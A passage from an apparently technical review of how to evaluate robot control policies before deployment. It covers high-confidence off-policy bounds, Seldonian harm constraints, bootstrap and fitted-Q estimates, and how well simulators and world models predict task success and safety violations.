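So far the candidate has been given. Usually a learning program has to find it, and the obvious source of data for the search is the same log. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out a procedure that keeps the guarantee intact:

1. Split the logs, with one fifth for the search and four fifths for the test.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate.
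3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the second part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The search can use any method, because the guarantee depends only on the test, but it should favor candidates that are likely to pass. One version of the procedure mixes the new policy with the old one, which keeps the weights small. For the insertion robot, an equal mixture would insert fast 55% of the time. The largest weight falls from 4.5 to 2.75, and Hoeffding's bound on the success rate rises from 55% to about 71%. Part of that gain comes from more frequent slow insertions, and part comes from the margin shrinking from 17 points to 11. A plant could move toward the faster policy in stages and collect new logs at each one.

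With the truncated bound, the procedure found a better policy for mountain car using 900 trajectories. A related version, which repeatedly retrained the policy, accepted a worse one in fewer than 0.6% of cases, when the limit was 5%. The bounds are therefore conservative and will reject many good policies along with the bad ones.

Testing several candidates on the same data breaks the guarantee. If two candidates are both below the required level, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 such candidates and independent errors, it can reach 64%. A learning program that compares thousands of networks on the test data and keeps the one with the highest bound mostly selects for bounds that are high by chance.

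A plant with a short list of candidates can instead make each test stricter. With 20 candidates, it would allow each test an error rate of 0.25%, and the bound for the insertion robot would drop from 55% to about 48%. That may be acceptable, but the list has to be complete before anyone looks at the test data. Regular retraining creates the same problem. If a factory tests a new version every month, each time on fresh data with a 5% error rate, and every version is bad, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%.

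As with any confidence bound, the 5% limits how often the procedure passes a bad policy. Thomas warns against reading it as the chance that a policy which has passed is bad. Suppose a supplier's training method produces only bad policies and the plant tests 100 of them, each on its own data. About five might pass, and all five would be bad. Short descriptions of the guarantee make this easy to miss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for example, describes it as certifying the solution that the algorithm returns. An inspector who sees only the policies that passed also needs to know how many failed.

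### What the guarantee assumes about the robot

Calculating the weights requires the probability of every logged action. An advertising system can record that it showed a banner with probability 0.5, but many robot logs contain only the movement. If a person corrected the arm by remote control, nobody knows how likely that correction was. The log also has to contain the command that the policy issued. If a speed limiter changed the command and the log contains only the resulting motion, the weight is calculated for an action the policy didn't choose. Engineers can estimate missing probabilities, but then the 95% confidence level is no longer guaranteed.

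Robot actions are usually continuous, which makes large weights hard to avoid. Suppose both policies add the same bell-curve noise to six motion commands, and the candidate's average command differs from the old policy's by only a fifth of a standard deviation in each. After 60 steps, the variance of the weight is about 1.8 million.

Coverage is a harder requirement, because the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If the old program always inserts slowly, for example, every log has a weight of 0.1/1, and the estimate for the candidate is 0.1 × 95% = 9.5%, when the true value is 72.5%. Thomas proves that missing coverage can only lower this kind of estimate on average, as long as returns are never negative, so the lower bound stays valid but is no longer informative.

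Some popular variants of the method lack even this protection. Weighted importance sampling, for example, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which makes the estimate much more stable. But with the all-slow log, it would give an estimate of 95% for a policy that mostly inserts fast. Thomas gives a similar counterexample and advises against using this variant when coverage is uncertain.

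A conventional waypoint program is a worst case because it is deterministic, meaning it always issues the same command in a given state. Its logs cover a candidate policy only where the candidate would issue that same command. Candidates are often deterministic too, since engineers tend to switch off random exploration before production, and a deterministic candidate will almost never match a logged continuous action exactly. Value-function methods don't need whole trajectories to match, but they also need coverage. The error bound in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) grows with a coverage number computed from the logs, which counts as infinite when the data don't determine a unique estimate.

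The remedy is to deliberately add randomness to the old policy. Jiang and Xie note that systems making one-step recommendations often include a small amount of random choice so that their logs will be useful later. A bad random choice on a robot may bend a pin, rather than just lose a click as it would on a website, so the plant has to accept some of the risk of the new behaviour to measure it. This seems reasonable for two insertion speeds that both look tolerable, but it is much harder to defend for movements that might hit a clamp.

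The last assumption is that the factory stays the same. The weights correct only for a change of policy. If a new supplier's cables are stiffer, or the gripper has worn since the logging period, the logs no longer represent the current cell. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate when conditions change, and mention that advertisers often retrain every day for this reason. The candidate policy may also cause the change, since a robot that inserts fast 90% of the time will probably wear out its gripper sooner than one that does so 20% of the time. The inequalities also require independent trajectories, and a jammed part can spoil several cycles in a row.

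### Average return and the probability of harm

Even when every assumption holds, a policy can meet a bound on average return and still cause rare, serious injuries. Suppose a plant accepts any policy whose success rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence. One policy seats 95% of its connectors, but once in 10,000 attempts it swings into a worker and breaks the worker's arm. If an injury counts as a failed attempt, these injuries lower the average return by at most 0.0001, so the policy passes given enough logs. On a line that runs 1,000 cycles a day, it would injure someone about every ten days.

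Penalizing injuries in the reward doesn't reliably solve this. If an injury subtracts 100 points, the average falls from 0.95 to about 0.94 and the candidate still passes. A penalty of 1,000 would lower the average to about 0.85, below the limit, but it would also widen the range of possible returns, and with it Hoeffding's margin, about a thousandfold. If the logs contain no injury, the penalty won't affect the estimate.

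Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed bounding the harm separately. They call algorithms that do this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of harm g, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm a, given data D, has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

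while it tries to maximise the return. The user only has to recognise harm in a trajectory, for instance by scoring it −1 if a harmful event occurred and 0 if not. In their reinforcement learning version, g is the candidate's expected harm minus that of the current policy. This promises only that things won't get worse, so a plant that already bends 2% of its pins could go on doing so. An absolute limit needs a different g. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) mentions the expected number of collisions as one possible measure.

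The 2019 experiment tested the idea on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved the treatment with between one and five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split between search and test to language models. It computes an upper bound on the harmfulness of a model's answers and returns no model if the bound is too high.

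A factory needs a bound on harm, but a useful one requires far more data. If none of the 1,000 insertion logs contains a harmful event, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the candidate policy causes harm in fewer than about 17% of attempts. Sharper inequalities would give a tighter bound, but they would still be limited by having only 200 logs of fast insertions. If fast insertions injured someone once in 1,000 attempts, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no injury in those 200.

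Missing coverage also becomes dangerous when the plant estimates harm. If the old program never inserts fast, a weighted count of injuries gives fast insertion a harm rate of zero, because the logs contain no fast attempts. The underestimate that made a bound on return cautious now makes the policy look safe. Thomas's dissertation suggests reversing the score before weighting it. The plant gives each harmless trajectory a 1, computes a lower bound on the candidate's rate of harmless trajectories, and subtracts it from 1 to get an upper bound on the rate of harm. Behaviour that the logs don't cover then counts as harmful. With the all-slow log, the estimated rate of harmless attempts is only 10%, so the plant would have to allow for harm in at least 90% of attempts, which is very pessimistic but safe.

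An all-or-nothing score doesn't measure how severe the harm is. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses importance weights to bound the full outcome distribution, so a user could examine the worst few percent of outcomes, such as the highest contact forces. Its results cover single decisions, and extending them to a robot that acts ten times a second would bring back the curse of horizon.

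None of these bounds covers harm that nobody thought to define, a limit that Thomas and colleagues state plainly for their own framework.

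## Estimating a robot policy's performance from logged data in practice

Strict bounds usually need more logs than a robot can supply, so Hanna and colleagues gave up the strict guarantee to get a useful bound from less data. They used bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many resampled versions of the same data to see how much it varies. Whereas a concentration inequality keeps the error rate at or below 5%, a bootstrap bound is only designed to have an error rate of about 5%, and with few logs the actual rate can be far from that. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe".

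### How the bootstrap produces a lower bound

The procedure works with any method that estimates a candidate policy's return from logs. To get a 95% bound from n trajectories:

1. Draw n trajectories at random from the log, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the candidate's average return from this resampled log.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 2,000 estimates.
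4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest.
5. Take the 100th lowest (5% of 2,000) as the lower bound.

In the earlier example of the insertion robot, importance weighting 1,000 logs gave an estimated success rate of 72.5%, and Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound near 55%. Bootstrapping the same weighted returns gives a lower bound of about 65%, so the candidate would now meet the plant's 60% requirement. The bootstrap bound is tighter because it uses only the spread of outcomes in the logs, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread.

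The bootstrap is therefore dangerous to rely on when harm is rare. If none of the 1,000 logs contains an injury, none of the 2,000 resampled logs can contain one either. The bootstrap's upper bound on the weighted injury rate is then zero, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of about 17% of attempts.

### Two estimators that use a learned model

Hanna and colleagues combined the bootstrap with two ways of estimating return. One is a model-based estimator, which uses the logs to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then simulates the candidate policy in this model many times and averages the returns. The bootstrap fits a new model to each resampled log.

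A learned model can be wrong for two reasons. First, the logs may not cover some situations. If they contain no examples of the arm pushing a crooked plug, the model's prediction of what happens next is a guess. More data can fix this if it includes crooked plugs. Second, the model may be of a type that can't represent the real behaviour, such as one that treats all contact as smooth when plugs stick and then jump. The estimate then settles on a wrong value however many logs the plant collects.

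The weighted doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. With a single decision per attempt, it is

estimate = model's prediction + weighted average of (actual return − predicted return)

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of fast insertions and 95% of slow ones succeed. The slow figure is right, but the true figure for fast insertions is 70%. For a candidate policy that inserts fast 90% of the time, the model predicts a success rate of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5%. In the logs, fast insertions succeed 10 points less often than predicted and carry 90% of the total weight, so the correction is −9 points. The resulting estimate is 72.5%, the correct figure despite the model's error. For longer tasks, the estimator makes a correction like this at every step. Because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of whole returns,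 the estimate varies less when the model is good.

With few logs, however, this estimator is biased towards the old policy's return. If the old policy is better, the bound for the new policy can be too high. Hanna and colleagues point out that this does no harm when the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one. It does matter when a plant has a fixed performance requirement.

### The original experiments

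Hanna and colleagues tested both estimators on two small simulated problems. One was a version of mountain car with up to 100 steps, where the logs came from a policy that acted at random and the candidate reached the goal in about 35 steps. In the other, CliffWorld, a point moves around cliffs towards a goal, with a large penalty for falling off. They computed 95% bounds from 2,000 resamples and repeated the test with fresh logs, 400 times for mountain car and 100 times for CliffWorld. They then compared the bounds with the candidate's true return, which they measured in a million simulated runs.

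Both methods generally approached the true return with less data than bootstrapped importance weighting did. Their error rates stayed near or below 5%, except with extremely small logs. (With only two trajectories, every method could exceed the limit.)

One version of the CliffWorld model was deliberately wrong. It used only constant, squared and cubed terms, although the true motion was linear. The model-based bound quickly settled well below the true return. This error was cautious, but Hanna and colleagues warn that a wrong model can just as easily make the bound too high. The wrong model also made the doubly robust bound worse than plain importance weighting at first, but the bound recovered as the logs grew.

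They also derived a formula for the largest error a model could cause. This limit scales with the largest possible return, so subtracting it from the bound would undo much of the saving in data. They advise testing the model's predictions on logs that weren't used to train it, giving more weight to actions the candidate policy would be more likely to take.

Neither problem involved a physical robot, and Hanna and colleagues leave robotics to later work. They recommend the model-based estimator if the candidate policy is deterministic or the probabilities behind the logged actions are unknown. Both conditions are common in robotics, but a robot's motion can also be hard to model, which is when that estimator is least trustworthy.

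### When the bootstrap is overconfident

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that bootstrapping a model-based or value-function estimate is valid if every state and action the candidate policy would produce has at least some fixed minimum probability in the logs. Valid here means that the error rate approaches its target as the data grow. When states or actions are continuous, as on a robot, the minimum-probability condition is "almost never satisfied".

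The bootstrap needs estimates that change smoothly with the data, but this estimate can jump. When the logs contain no example of an action, the estimator uses a default assumption, and a single example replaces that assumption entirely. Even with good coverage, a limited log tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. With only one logged example, all the resamples are identical and the interval shrinks to a single point.

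Kostrikov and Nachum propose two remedies. One is to blend the data with the default assumption, so that a single example no longer causes a jump. The bootstrap then becomes valid in large samples, but the estimate it applies to is deliberately biased, so the interval may miss the true return. The other is to add copies of the data with raised and lowered rewards, which widens the interval. Their theory guarantees that the interval is wide enough only if the rewards change by more than 120 times the largest reward, when the discount factor is 0.99. They found that much smaller changes can work in practice, and they got accurate intervals on simulated continuous control tasks. A plant would still have to choose the size of the change without knowing the true return.

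*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) uses these bounds to decide when a policy is ready to run. In each round, the learner receives new logs from the current controller, trains on some of them and tests on the rest. The learned policy takes over once the 95% lower bound on its return exceeds the current controller's estimated return.

Their experiment again used mountain car, with up to ten rounds of 300 trajectories each, 20 for training and 280 for testing. Bootstrapped weighted importance sampling never detected that the new policy was better. The model-based and doubly robust bounds detected it by the fourth round for one learning method. Four rounds require 1,200 trajectories, which a line running 1,000 cycles a day would produce in little more than a day. But the controller that produced the logs acted at random 30% of the time, which few plants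 would accept.

Radi and colleagues used new data for every test, so a policy can't pass just because the learner fitted it to the test data. But each further round gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, as with monthly retraining.

### Fitted Q evaluation on physical robots

Fitted Q evaluation estimates a candidate's return without a model of the robot or the probabilities of the logged actions. It trains a network, Q(s, a), to predict the return from taking action a in state s and then following the candidate. At the last step of a logged attempt, the training target is the outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step it is

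γ × Q(next state, the action the candidate would take there)

Training repeats until the predictions are consistent with each other. The estimate is then the average Q-value of the candidate policy's first action across the logged starting states.

Suppose a robot has to align a plug and then push it in. In the logs, alignment works 90% of the time, and fast pushes from an aligned position succeed 70% of the time. If the task can't succeed without alignment and rewards aren't discounted, the estimated success rate for a candidate policy that always pushes fast is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The two rates can come from different trajectories. But if the logs contain no fast pushes, the network still produces an estimate for them, which is only a guess.

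Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hanna, adapted the method to policies that act on camera images and tested it directly on the kind of robot that the bootstrap paper left for later. *RoboFQE* uses a pretrained vision network to process the images and a second model to classify each attempt as a success or failure from its final image.

The physical test used an SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm, on three block-stacking tasks. The log held 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by an imitation-learned policy. Deng and colleagues used it to estimate the success rates of three other policies, and ran each policy 100 times per task to measure the true rates, which were 33%, 58.5% and 81%. The estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true rate, which would be about six percentage points for the best policy. Their correlation with the true rates was 0.90, even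 though the success detector mislabelled about one attempt in six.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The three policies had learned from the demonstrations in the log, so they probably behaved much like the logged robot. Their success rates were also more than 20 percentage points apart. Deng and colleagues report uncertainty ranges for their estimator's error, but no lower bound on any policy's success rate. Adding a bootstrap would require retraining the network on every resampled log and would not fix the problems that Kostrikov and Nachum identified.

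Simulated tests on LIBERO, a benchmark of household manipulation tasks, show how much the estimates depend on the logs. The main log had 50 successful human demonstrations per task and 25 attempts by partly trained policies, which often failed. Deng and colleagues also tried a log with only the demonstrations.

| Task group | Step limit | Error with both kinds of log | Error with demonstrations only |
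|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 23.1% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 30.9% |

The estimator needs examples of failure to learn which states lead to it. Without them, it overestimates the value of those states and can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five tasks, it instead underestimated the policy's performance, probably because the logs contained few examples of the later stages. The estimate was 3.61 completed tasks per chain, while the policy completed 4.32 on average.

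The most worrying result was for a policy that moved at random and never succeeded. Its true return was zero, but RoboFQE's estimates for it were at least as high as those for trained policies. On the Spatial tasks, adding this one policy to the comparison lowered the correlation between estimated and true returns from 0.93 to 0.54. An engineer would recognise random motion at once, but might miss a trained policy that departs from the logged behaviour only when a part is crooked.

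In *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fitted Q evaluation to choose which version of a reinforcement learning policy to run on a physical robot for the first time. They recorded a four-legged robot moving at random through a room for one or two hours and trained a navigation policy on the recording. They scored the policy with fitted Q evaluation after every 1,000 training steps and ran the best-scoring version on the robot. With two hours of data and the larger vision network, the robot reached 85% to 100% of its goals, depending on the room.

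Liu and colleagues compared the scores with actual success only in simulation, where the rank correlation was 0.91. (A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.) The method gives no confidence bound. To avoid collisions, a separate laser sensor stopped forward motion near obstacles. Random movement gave the logs unusually broad coverage, which would be much harder to get from an arm that handles delicate parts.

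### Attempts cut short by a time limit

Logged attempts often end at a time limit, and the record doesn't show whether the robot was stuck or a second away from success. Counting every time-out as a failure makes a persistent policy look worse than it is. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, try to correct this by estimating how far each moment is from success. (They are a different group from the one behind the connector experiments.)

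"Liveness" is a term from control theory for whether a system ever reaches a desired state. The value of a state s followed by s′ is

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{ l(s), V(s′) }

where l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and 1 if it isn't. A state k steps before success then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is about −0.81 at ten steps from success and 0.27 at a hundred, and it approaches 1 when success never comes. The method first learns these values from successful attempts and then uses them in place of l(s) for the whole log. If an attempt that timed out passed through a situation resembling one from a successful attempt, its value improves.

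The group tested this method in simulation on moving a bowl and fitting a square nut onto a peg, with 200 training attempts for each task, and on towel folding with a physical Franka arm. It was the best of the methods compared at detecting when success was within reach. On the towel task, its score was more than twice that of the best standard method. But it was slightly worse than the others at detecting attempts that were going to fail, because some hopeless situations look like promising ones.

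That error is worse on a first run, because excessive optimism may lead engineers to approve a bad policy, while treating every time-out as a failure may lead them to reject a good one. The method also needs attempts by the policy it evaluates, so it can't provide evidence before that policy has run. It could help engineers interpret a short supervised trial, but it gives no confidence bound on the policy's success rate. Even the physical test didn't evaluate a learned policy, because a person was steering the arm.

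### Prediction error at the moments that matter

A check that takes less work is to compare the candidate's chosen actions with those of a human demonstrator in the same recorded situations. Engineers often use the average difference to compare imitation-learned policies, but it gives equal weight to important and unimportant moments. A gripper can carry a bottle along many acceptable paths, but it may fail to grasp the bottle if it is off by a few millimetres.

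*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the mean squared error (MSE) only in short, decisive segments, such as grasping or insertion. An AI model that can interpret video selects the segments. The method also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would during a real run and allows for small differences in timing.

Huang and colleagues compared 27 versions of imitation-learned policies across 49 simulated tasks. Lower error should mean a higher success rate, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1. The correlation was −0.87 for their measure and −0.61 for ordinary error. Their measure also ranked the most successful policy first, while the policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

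The physical results were weaker. A Franka arm poured water, arranged a computer mouse, folded towels and pulled out plugs, with unfamiliar objects in some tests and unfamiliar surroundings in others. The new measure identified the best policy in four of the eight settings, compared with two for ordinary error. It worked better for pouring and arranging than for folding and unplugging, where different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, so the measure partly reflected differences in their styles. It produces a ranking without a confidence bound, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for physical runs.

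It is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, which may find a good method that no demonstrator used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can misjudge valid approaches missing from the demonstrations.

A much larger physical test shows that ordinary action error can be badly misleading. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared this error with success in 930 runs of 82 imitation-learned policy versions on an SO-101 arm. Among the policy types trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to do worse on the robot, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. Part of this reversal came from scoring the types over different lengths of time, but two types scored over the same length had almost equal errors and success rates of 38% and 73%.

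The main reason was that some policies never moved the arm from its resting position. The policy type with the lowest error failed this way in 96% of its runs. The recorded demonstrations couldn't reveal this failure because the human demonstrator always moved. Critical segments probably wouldn't reveal it either, since they begin once the robot is doing something important. In runs of one policy type where the arm did start moving, Cowling found that lower error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

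### Choosing a policy and approving one

Gao and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation can help choose between policies but can't validate behaviour that the logs don't support. The evidence for this limitation is strong. RoboFQE gave a useless random policy a good score, and demonstrations didn't reveal that some policies would never start.

A good model can predict situations it has never seen. In CliffWorld, a linear model could do this because the true motion was linear, but being sure of that required knowing the physics, since the logs alone couldn't show that the motion stayed linear in situations they didn't cover. Engineers may know similarly well how an arm moves through free space, but they know much less about how a bent cable will behave against the edge of a hole.

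A plant can also count unfamiliar behaviour as failure, as Thomas's reversed harm score does. The mountain car model did something similar by assuming that the car stayed put whenever the logs had no example of an action. With a learned estimator, this requires knowing when the candidate policy does something the logs don't cover. That is easy with a table of positions and speeds, but Deng and colleagues say that measuring how the estimates depend on coverage is still an open question with camera images.

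These methods are reliable mainly for choosing between similar policies. Deng and colleagues recommend theirs for policies whose actions stay within the logged behaviour, such as versions from one training process. Cowling's results show that comparisons between different types of policy can be misleading. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the best candidate is good enough to run.

None of these robot studies tried to predict injuries, collisions or excessive force. Fitted Q evaluation could in principle predict such events if they replaced success as the outcome, but if the logs contain no collisions, it would probably predict almost none for any policy. For now, the most defensible use of these estimates is to choose which candidate policy gets a slow physical trial behind a fence, with separate safety functions in place. If the estimate is wrong, the plant should then lose only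 time and perhaps a few connectors.

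## What simulators and world models can predict about safety

Running a candidate policy in a simulator can reveal its mistakes before it controls a real robot. Unlike off-policy evaluation, simulation doesn't depend on the coverage of the logs, but its results are only as accurate as its physics. In recent experiments, simulated results agreed well with real ones on which policies complete their tasks, but a direct comparison of safety violations found almost no agreement.

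### How a policy runs in a simulator

A physics simulator contains a model of the robot cell, with the shape, mass and friction of each object. It generates the camera images and joint readings that the robot would receive, and the policy turns them into an action. The simulator then calculates the resulting forces and contacts, advances the scene by a fraction of a second, and generates the next images. Because the simulator tracks the exact position of every object, a simple rule can detect a violation, such as a cup tilting past a set angle.

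Building a simulated scene takes a lot of work. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreated a tabletop robot in a simulator. They matched the position of the arm and both cameras, scanned the background in 3D, and generated models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph. They then adjusted the lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation. A photograph shows an object's shape but not its weight or how slippery it is, which affect how well the gripper can hold it.

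A world model replaces the hand-built scene with a neural network trained on robot videos. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a run starts from real camera images. The policy takes these images as input and outputs joint velocities, which the system converts into the gripper's new position using ordinary geometry. The world model generates the next video frames to match that position, the policy responds to those frames, and the loop continues for 30 seconds.

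A world model doesn't require anyone to model the scene by hand, but it produces only video. Another AI model has to classify the task as a success or failure from the images. A plant that defines a harmful event as contact above a force limit couldn't detect one this way, because generated video contains no force readings.

### How to measure agreement with reality

Researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and on a robot, then compare the results. "Correlation" usually means the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the pairs of results lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope. Neither Pearson nor rank correlation shows whether the simulated results are accurate. Checking that requires measuring the gap between the simulated and real results.

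Suppose three policies cause harmful events at these rates:

| Policy | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 40% |

Both correlations equal 1, but the simulated and real figures differ by an average of 21 percentage points. A plant with a 5% limit would approve all three policies based on the simulated figures, and all three would exceed the limit in practice. The simulator would still be useful for picking policy A.

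### Strong results on task success

World models can now rank policies very well. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated attempts, which took only 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robot runs.

That result is for a progress score from 0 to 5. With a plain success rate, the correlation was 0.901. The progress score gives partial credit when the world model breaks down, for example 3 points if an object falls apart in the video just as the gripper touches it. This is reasonable for ranking, because the policy didn't cause the failure, but the run doesn't show what the contact would have done. Jeon and colleagues found that these breakdowns occur mainly during contact, which is also when a robot damages things.

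The AI judge was lenient too. In about 100 runs that people also scored, its scores were roughly one point higher than theirs on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Adding one point to every policy's score doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation can't rule out this kind of error.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to resemble places such as mine tunnels and operating rooms. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that the method could support safe evaluation before a robot enters such places. But they didn't compare the scores with runs in those places. The correlation shows that the ranking hardly changes when the background does, which is weak evidence about how a robot would behave in a real mine or operating room.

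In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) also checked absolute success rates. They ran eight versions of a policy from the same 300 starting states in both their world model and the LIBERO physics simulator. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. Because LIBERO is also a simulator, the result shows how well a learned simulator can imitate a hand-built one, but it cannot reveal errors that the two share.

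For comparison, they tested a publicly available world model built on the same video generator as theirs. Its correlation was high, at 0.91, but it underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points.

Davies and colleagues then used *PrimeSim* for reinforcement learning. After 200 training steps inside the world model, the policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, close to the world model's estimate of 71.9%. These results are encouraging, but the training run was short. A longer run gives the policy more chances to learn actions that work only because of an error in the simulator. Plant operators should therefore be wary of test results from the same simulator that trained the policy.

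*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictions of a world model, built on Google's video generator Veo, with more than 1,600 runs on real robots. The comparison covers eight versions of Google's Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. The world model predicted the policies' relative performance well but underestimated their absolute success rates. *WorldGym* also reports a high correlation between success rates in a world model and on real robots.

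Choromanski and colleagues also searched the world model for situations in which a policy would act unsafely, and later reproduced unsafe behaviours from this search on the physical robot. This may be the most valuable use of a world model for safety, because the model doesn't have to predict failure rates accurately. If the arm does something dangerous in simulation and the real arm does the same under controlled conditions, the engineers have found a real hazard, however often it occurs.

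### World models that invent successful grasps

A world model can also predict success when the robot's action should fail. In the model's prediction, for example, the gripper misses an object, but the object rises with it anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, describe this tendency, which earlier work had identified, and attribute it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations and so include few missed grasps or slipping parts. Fitted Q evaluation had a similar problem when its logs contained no failures.

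To test for such errors, Li and colleagues took recorded arm movements and shifted their end points, so that the gripper would often arrive in the wrong place. They generated videos for 160 of these altered movements, and three people checked each video for physically implausible interactions. The team's own model produced such interactions in 48% of the videos. The rates for four other world models ranged from 7.5% to 54%.

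A second network, trained on human labels of defects in generated videos, scored the world model's videos, and these scores served as a reward for training the world model further. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

That is a large improvement, but the checkers could only mark what looked wrong. They would have no reason to mark a video that shows a firm grip on a part that would really slip. Li and colleagues had no real recordings of the altered movements to compare with, so the share of wrong outcomes could be well above 6%.

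World models can therefore underestimate success, as the Veo model did, or overestimate it, as a model would if it wrongly showed the robot grasping objects. A plant can't correct the predicted success rate by subtracting a fixed margin unless it has measured the error for its own task.

### Violations in simulation and on a real arm

Success rates don't show whether a simulator can predict safety violations. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same policies in matched scenes in a physics simulator and on a physical Franka arm. They had fine-tuned three pretrained robot models, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, on safe, successful demonstrations, so all three had learned these tasks by imitation.

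Each policy attempted two household tasks. In the clutter task, the robot had to retrieve an object from a crowded table without dropping or toppling anything. In a shortened cabinet task, it had to open a drawer without knocking over objects along the way. Each policy attempted each task in a scene that matched its fine-tuning and in changed scenes. In half of the changed runs the target object had a new colour, and in the other half the objects were in new positions.

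The experiment tested three policies on two tasks in two kinds of scene, which made twelve combinations, or cells. Each cell had 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones, for a total of 720 runs across all cells. In simulation, an automatic monitor checked the safety rules at every step without stopping the robot, so a run could both succeed and violate a rule. On the physical arm, the operator judged the outcome.

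Across the twelve cells, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation. For the violation rate it was 0.09. The counts show how this happened:

| Violations in 30 runs (simulated / real) | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar scene | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed scenes | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
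| Cabinet, familiar scene | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed scenes | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

The real robot violated a rule in 123 of 360 runs, and the simulated one in 46. The simulator showed none of the clutter violations. In the changed cabinet scenes, it ranked the policies in reverse order, so choosing the policy with the fewest simulated violations would have meant choosing the one with the most real violations.

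Simulation predicts which policy is safer less reliably than Peng and colleagues conclude. In six comparisons, one policy had a higher violation rate than another in simulation, but only two of those differences held on the real arm. Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, though not how unsafe it is, because the rate of success without a violation ranked the policies identically in simulation and on the real arm. That measure depends heavily on competence, since a policy that rarely finishes the task can rarely finish it safely.

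### Why the violation rates disagreed

Rare events are hard to compare, but violations weren't rare here. They occurred in about a third of the real runs.

The small sample is a better objection, but it only partly holds. With twelve pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Chance could also explain some differences within a cell, such as 6 violations against 4, but not the difference in the changed clutter scenes, where there were 53 violations in 90 real runs and none in 90 simulated ones.

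The disagreement came mostly from the changed scenes. In the familiar scenes, the totals were close, with 27 simulated violations and 33 real ones in 180 runs each. After the changes, the real total rose to 90 while the simulated total fell to 19. The simulated and real counts in the table have a correlation of 0.79 across the six familiar cells and −0.80 across the six changed ones. Six points are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and GR00T's cabinet results strongly influence both. Still, the pattern is worrying for a first run, because a plant relies on simulation most for conditions it hasn't yet tried on the robot.

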